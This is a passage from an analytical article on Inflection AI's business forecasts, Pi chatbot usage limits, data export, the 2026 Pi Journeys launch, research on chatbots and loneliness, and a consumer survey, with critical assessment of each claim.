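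UiPath's choice of GPT-5.1 is also evidence against the forecast. OpenAI released that model a year after White said existing ones were good enough, and UiPath, which sells to Inflection's intended customers, thought the newer model was a better default. The choice doesn't show that UiPath's customers needed long reasoning, because developers can turn the model's reasoning down or off.

Price made the forecast even harder to defend. White may have been right that many businesses could manage with a model from 2024, but they had no reason to do so once OpenAI's newer everyday model cost slightly less than Inflection 3.0.

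Figures on business adoption are less conclusive. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to $20 billion in 2025, according to The Deep View's *Breakthrough*, but the total includes both consumers and businesses and doesn't show how much of the growth came from better models. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made "practical adoption" the goal for 2026. That partly supports White, who had argued that businesses needed help using AI more than a larger model.

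Some of the demand White had identified was real. Axios reported that Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, complained in 2026 that closed frontier models were too expensive and that their protection of intellectual property was unclear. Karp sells software to the same companies, so he has an interest in the argument. IBM described Inkling as a model for developers to adapt to their own needs, which is close to what Inflection had offered businesses in 2024. But Inkling is open-weight and much newer than Inflection 3.0, so businesses that want such a model are no longer natural customers for Inflection.

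### Agents that read the screen

White was most accurate about agents. Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. He told Tech Brew in March 2025 that this approach "works 40% of the time" and would improve, as speech recognition had. He gave no source for the figure, but OpenAI had reported in January that its agent completed 38 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a widely used test.

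Such a low figure is possible even when an agent rarely makes a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 91 per cent of the time completes a ten-step task only 39 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, about 99 per cent. In November 2025 Belkin called improving agents' reliability a "massive opportunity", and the podcast's notes use the phrase "march of 9s" for this kind of progress.

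In September 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 61 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a revised version of OSWorld. UiPath now has its own screen-operating agent, ScreenPlay, and UiPath's *Cloud platform release notes* list a control on how much customers can use it. The notes give no success rate, so they don't show how well ScreenPlay works in an office.

White had called the combination of a language model and UiPath's fixed software "a stepping stone" until screen-reading improved. This was a sensible plan for 2025, when a business could not trust its accounts to an agent that failed more often than it succeeded. Fixed automations remain useful for tasks that must happen the same way every time, but someone has to set up each one in advance. A reliable screen-reading agent would remove much of that work and part of the reason for buying a consultancy that specialised in it.

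## Pi: from usage limits to a return to the consumer market

Inflection came close to switching Pi off but never did. In May 2024, while White's team was planning its business product, the chatbot still had about 6 million monthly users and more than a million daily users, according to VentureBeat. That means the average user opened it on roughly five days a month. No later figure is public.

That month Inflection began cutting back. It had earlier announced that Pi was on 13 platforms, including Instagram, Telegram and text messages. Neowin reported in *Inflection AI drops support for Pi AI on messaging apps* that the company had quietly ended support for services such as WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, leaving Pi's website and its own phone apps. Engineers have to maintain a 
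connection to each platform, and Inflection had few engineers left.

### The limit on free use

On 26 August 2024, White announced in *The Future of Pi* that Inflection would cap the number of messages free users could send. Every reply uses GPU time, and the company wanted to save its resources for the business product. White told Axios that some people were sending many messages a minute "for hours at a time", and that capping them would save a meaningful amount of computing without affecting many others. He did not say what the cap would be. Axios also reported that until very recently Inflection had considered phasing out the consumer version entirely.

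In his post, White argued that Pi had turned out differently from the personal AI its founders had planned. He wrote that people were finding "the most value in using Pi to help them in their work", and cited career questions and productivity tips. He gave no figures, and the claim suited a company about to launch a product for offices. Two years later, Inflection argued nearly the opposite, that people want more from AI than productivity.

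### Taking conversations elsewhere

On the same day, Inflection released a tool that let users export their conversations from Pi's "Manage History" page as a searchable text file, to keep or to load into another chatbot. The file carried a digital signature, which let the receiving service check where the file came from and whether anyone had altered it. Inflection worked on this with the Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that Apple, Meta and Google formed to help people move their data between services, according to VentureBeat.

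White's claim that Inflection was the first to let people "own your own intelligence" was an exaggeration. Data Transfer Initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) pointed out that many of the major AI systems already let users download their history. Pi's export did have one advantage, a documented format that other companies could design for. Those companies still had to build the import tools, and the Data Transfer Initiative made encouraging them to do so its next task.

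Moving a transcript to another chatbot also does not transfer Pi's manner, which comes from the fine-tuned model. The other chatbot could read that a user's father had been ill, but it would respond in its own way.

Neowin's *Inflection pivots from personal chatbot after Microsoft nabs founders* raised the possibility that the export tool meant Inflection would eventually retire Pi. The suspicion was reasonable given what Axios had learned, but in December 2024 White told Hays he had no plans to end consumer access.

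### Why keep a free chatbot?

White explained to Hays that "we still learn a lot from it". He also described two messages he received over Thanksgiving. One was a video of someone's mother, who said she used Pi all the time. The other came from an IT worker in India who had had suicidal thoughts, tried Pi on the advice of a Reddit forum and said he was feeling much better. Some people clearly valued Pi for more than work, but those it had failed to help were less likely to write to White.

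In March 2025 he made a fuller case to Tech Brew, based on Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation. He said this status and the board's support let the company make choices that might look like "giving Pi away for free". The status also gave people a way to ask why they should trust Inflection not to abandon them. He mentioned "some really bad incidents" at Character.ai, which he thought had hurt both people and the AI industry. He added that Inflection learned from Pi how people use AI at work.

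Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation allows it to keep an unprofitable service going for the public's benefit but doesn't require it to. Generally, only shareholders, not customers, can sue such a company for neglecting its purpose. Inflection already had this status in the summer of 2024, when it was considering phasing Pi out. Pi's usefulness to the company protected users better than the legal status did.

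### From "coworker" back to companion

Inflection's description of itself changed gradually. In August 2025 its website advertised a "Coworker, not copilot", and White wrote there of "reimagining" Pi's conversational ability for large companies. But the same page opened with "Built for people, and the brands they love". *Inflection AI*, an undated and apparently later entry in the directory of the French trade association Numeum, describes the company as "empowering people and brands" and lists Pi ahead of the models for businesses.

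White spoke at the HumanX technology conference and afterwards wrote in *HumanX* that the industry had moved on to coding and agents, but that most of this "still feels transactional". He wanted AI that knew its users well, and said that Pi "maps out 88+ emotional states over time" in its conversations. He did not say how Inflection defined these states or how often Pi identified them correctly.

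White added that the goal was not for the AI to mirror users' personalities "sycophantically". OpenRouter's *Inflection* says that the company trained the 3.0 version of Pi to mirror a user's tone and style, including emojis. A chatbot can copy someone's tone without flattering them, but one that adapts to people's moods also has to be able to disagree with them, and no public test shows how well Pi does this.

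### Pi Journeys

On 21 July 2026 Inflection AI launched Inflection AI Labs, a programme of public experiments and research. Its first experiment was an app called Pi Journeys. The company also updated Pi, improving its voice, conversation and memory and adding tools for reminders, to-do lists and shopping.

White said he wanted AI to be "more relational than transactional". VentureBeat's *Inflection AI returns to consumer market with Pi Journeys after Microsoft upheaval* reports that he sees AI progressing from raw IQ to emotional, then agentic, and finally relational intelligence. Inflection uses the last term for AI that takes account of a user's relationships and stage of life. Hoffman said that AI should amplify people, not replace them, and that giving everyone this kind of help would produce "superagency", a word he had used as the title of a 2025 book.

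Inflection AI's *Journeys AI* gives the app the same name and describes how it works. The user says where they are in life, and the home screen changes to match. The app helps caregivers keep track of appointments and medicines, and helps young adults reply to texts and make plans. For someone in mid-life, it will "flag who you’ve gone quiet on". It also has a private journal without prompts.

The app keeps notes on the people, dates and events that come up in conversation, and the user can see and edit every note. Inflection says it does not collect the user's address book, so the app has notes only on people the user has mentioned. It can draft a message, such as an apology, but sends nothing without the user's approval.

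Suppose a woman tells the app that her brother has a job interview on Friday. It could save the date, suggest on Friday evening that she ask him how it went, and offer a draft message. But if she has already phoned him and not told the app, it may remind her to get in touch anyway. An app that read her call log would avoid this mistake but would collect much more information about her. Her brother has not agreed to have notes kept about him, and Inflection's promise about seeing and editing them applies to her, not to him.

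### Does it bring people closer?

Fortune (2023) reported that Suleyman saw the original Pi chatbot as a tool to help people deal with loneliness. Many people now worry that chatbots make loneliness worse by replacing human company. According to VentureBeat, Inflection responds that an AI with structured knowledge of someone's relationships can encourage them to connect with other people.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. But its longest experiment lasted only a week.

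*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation but let them decide how long to talk, so loneliness may have been a cause or a result of heavy use.

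Neither study tested an app that prompts people to contact their friends. Pi Journeys could do better than an ordinary companion chatbot, because it succeeds when the user puts the phone down and goes to see someone. But a user who has talked through a quarrel with the app may feel less need to talk to the friend, and the friend may think less of an apology on learning that software drafted it. White announced the 2024 cap to save computing power, but the findings on heavy use suggest another reason for it, since the people who chatted for hours may also have been those most at risk of dependence.

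Inflection could test its claim by giving half of a group of new users a version without the reminders about other people. After a few months, it could compare how often each half had called or met their friends. It has not published such a test.

### What the survey found

The first research from Labs, Inflection AI's *State of Consumer AI Research Report 2026* (2026), was a survey of more than 1,000 Americans who had used an AI assistant in the past week. They had used 4.2 different assistants on average, and Inflection concluded that the race to become everyone's single assistant "may already be over".

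That conclusion goes too far. Someone who tried four assistants and kept one would still count as having used four. The launch announcement gives more relevant figures, roughly two AI tools a day and three a week. These are credible because PYMNTS's *AI Becomes a Daily Habit* (2026) also found that the average user relies on two to three. But one of those tools could get most of the use. Two of the five types of user that Inflection identified largely stick to a single assistant, and the company didn't say how many respondents belonged to each type.

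Inflection also asked respondents which future abilities would be most valuable. Answers included acting as a coach, a chef who suggests recipes or a DJ who picks music. Inflection reported that 80 per cent chose at least one "emotionally supportive role" and 55 per cent chose more than one.

These percentages depend heavily on how many such roles were on the list. Inflection names four: listener, companion, encourager and partner. If those were the only ones, and everyone in the 55 per cent chose exactly two, then an average of 34 per cent of respondents would have chosen each role. Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* found that 12 per cent of online adults in the US and UK see generative AI as a friend or companion. The two results can both be right, because Forrester asked about present attitudes and surveyed a wider population. Forrester also expects use of AI companions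 to grow quickly. Still, choosing "encourager" from a list does not show that someone wants a companion.

The users who put most weight on emotional understanding seem the most natural customers for Pi, but they were the smallest of the five groups. Inflection also asked people to imagine AI assistants as dinner guests or animals. It reported that people pictured ChatGPT as a golden retriever and Claude as a wise owl, but gave no result for Pi.

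Inflection did not publish the questionnaire, the survey dates, the exact number of respondents or a margin of error. It also did not say how it found the respondents or whether it weighted their answers to match the population. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the 80 per cent figure would usually be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. That margin means little if the company recruited respondents from a select group, such as its own customers.

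### Several models in place of one

Inflection built Pi on a single model of its own, but by July 2026 the chatbot probably ran on several. Inflection AI said in its launch announcement that Pi ran on a system "orchestrated across custom fine-tuned models", and VentureBeat reported that the company no longer relied on one proprietary model. OpenRouter still lists Inflection 3 Pi as the model behind the chatbot, which is probably out of date.

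In a typical system of this kind, a program examines each request and sends it to a suitable model. A small, cheap model might set a reminder, while a larger one replies to a grieving user. This approach saves money and lets a company replace one model without rebuilding the rest, which is useful for a firm that no longer competes to build the most advanced models. Inflection has not explained how its own system divides the work.

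Using several models also makes it harder to keep Pi's personality consistent. White argued in 2024 that fine-tuning keeps a chatbot's character stable, but Inflection now has to fine-tune each model to sound like the same Pi. The models also need to share a memory, so that the one that handles reminders can use what the user told the one that handles conversation.

The company has not named the base models it fine-tuned. The best clue is the Llama-based test version of Pi, but the public version may not use Llama. Some of the models behind Pi could also be based on Inflection's own.

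### A testing ground for business products

Inflection continued to pursue business customers after returning to the consumer market. According to VentureBeat, White argues that consumer products let the company test ideas quickly. Inflection planned to bring relational intelligence to its business products within six months.

This makes sense for the parts of a product that both markets share, such as memory and the tone of a conversation. A wealth manager could use an assistant that remembers a client's children and upcoming retirement. But consumers can't show Inflection whether its software works with a bank's records or meets a regulator's rules. The privacy promises would also be hard to carry over to a business product. Pi Journeys remembers only the people its user mentions, while a business would probably also want an assistant to learn about clients from its sales database and email.

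Inflection also saw a gap in the consumer market because many rivals were concentrating on businesses and software developers. Others have seen it too, including Instinct, a new competitor that Dotson (2026) reported on in September in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*. Instinct's valuation is two and a half times what investors thought Inflection was worth in 2023, and it has new money to spend on the same everyday uses.

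In its announcement, Inflection gave no price for Pi Journeys and did not explain how the consumer products would make money, the problem Suleyman had been unable to solve. The six months for the business version end in January 2027. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of its release.
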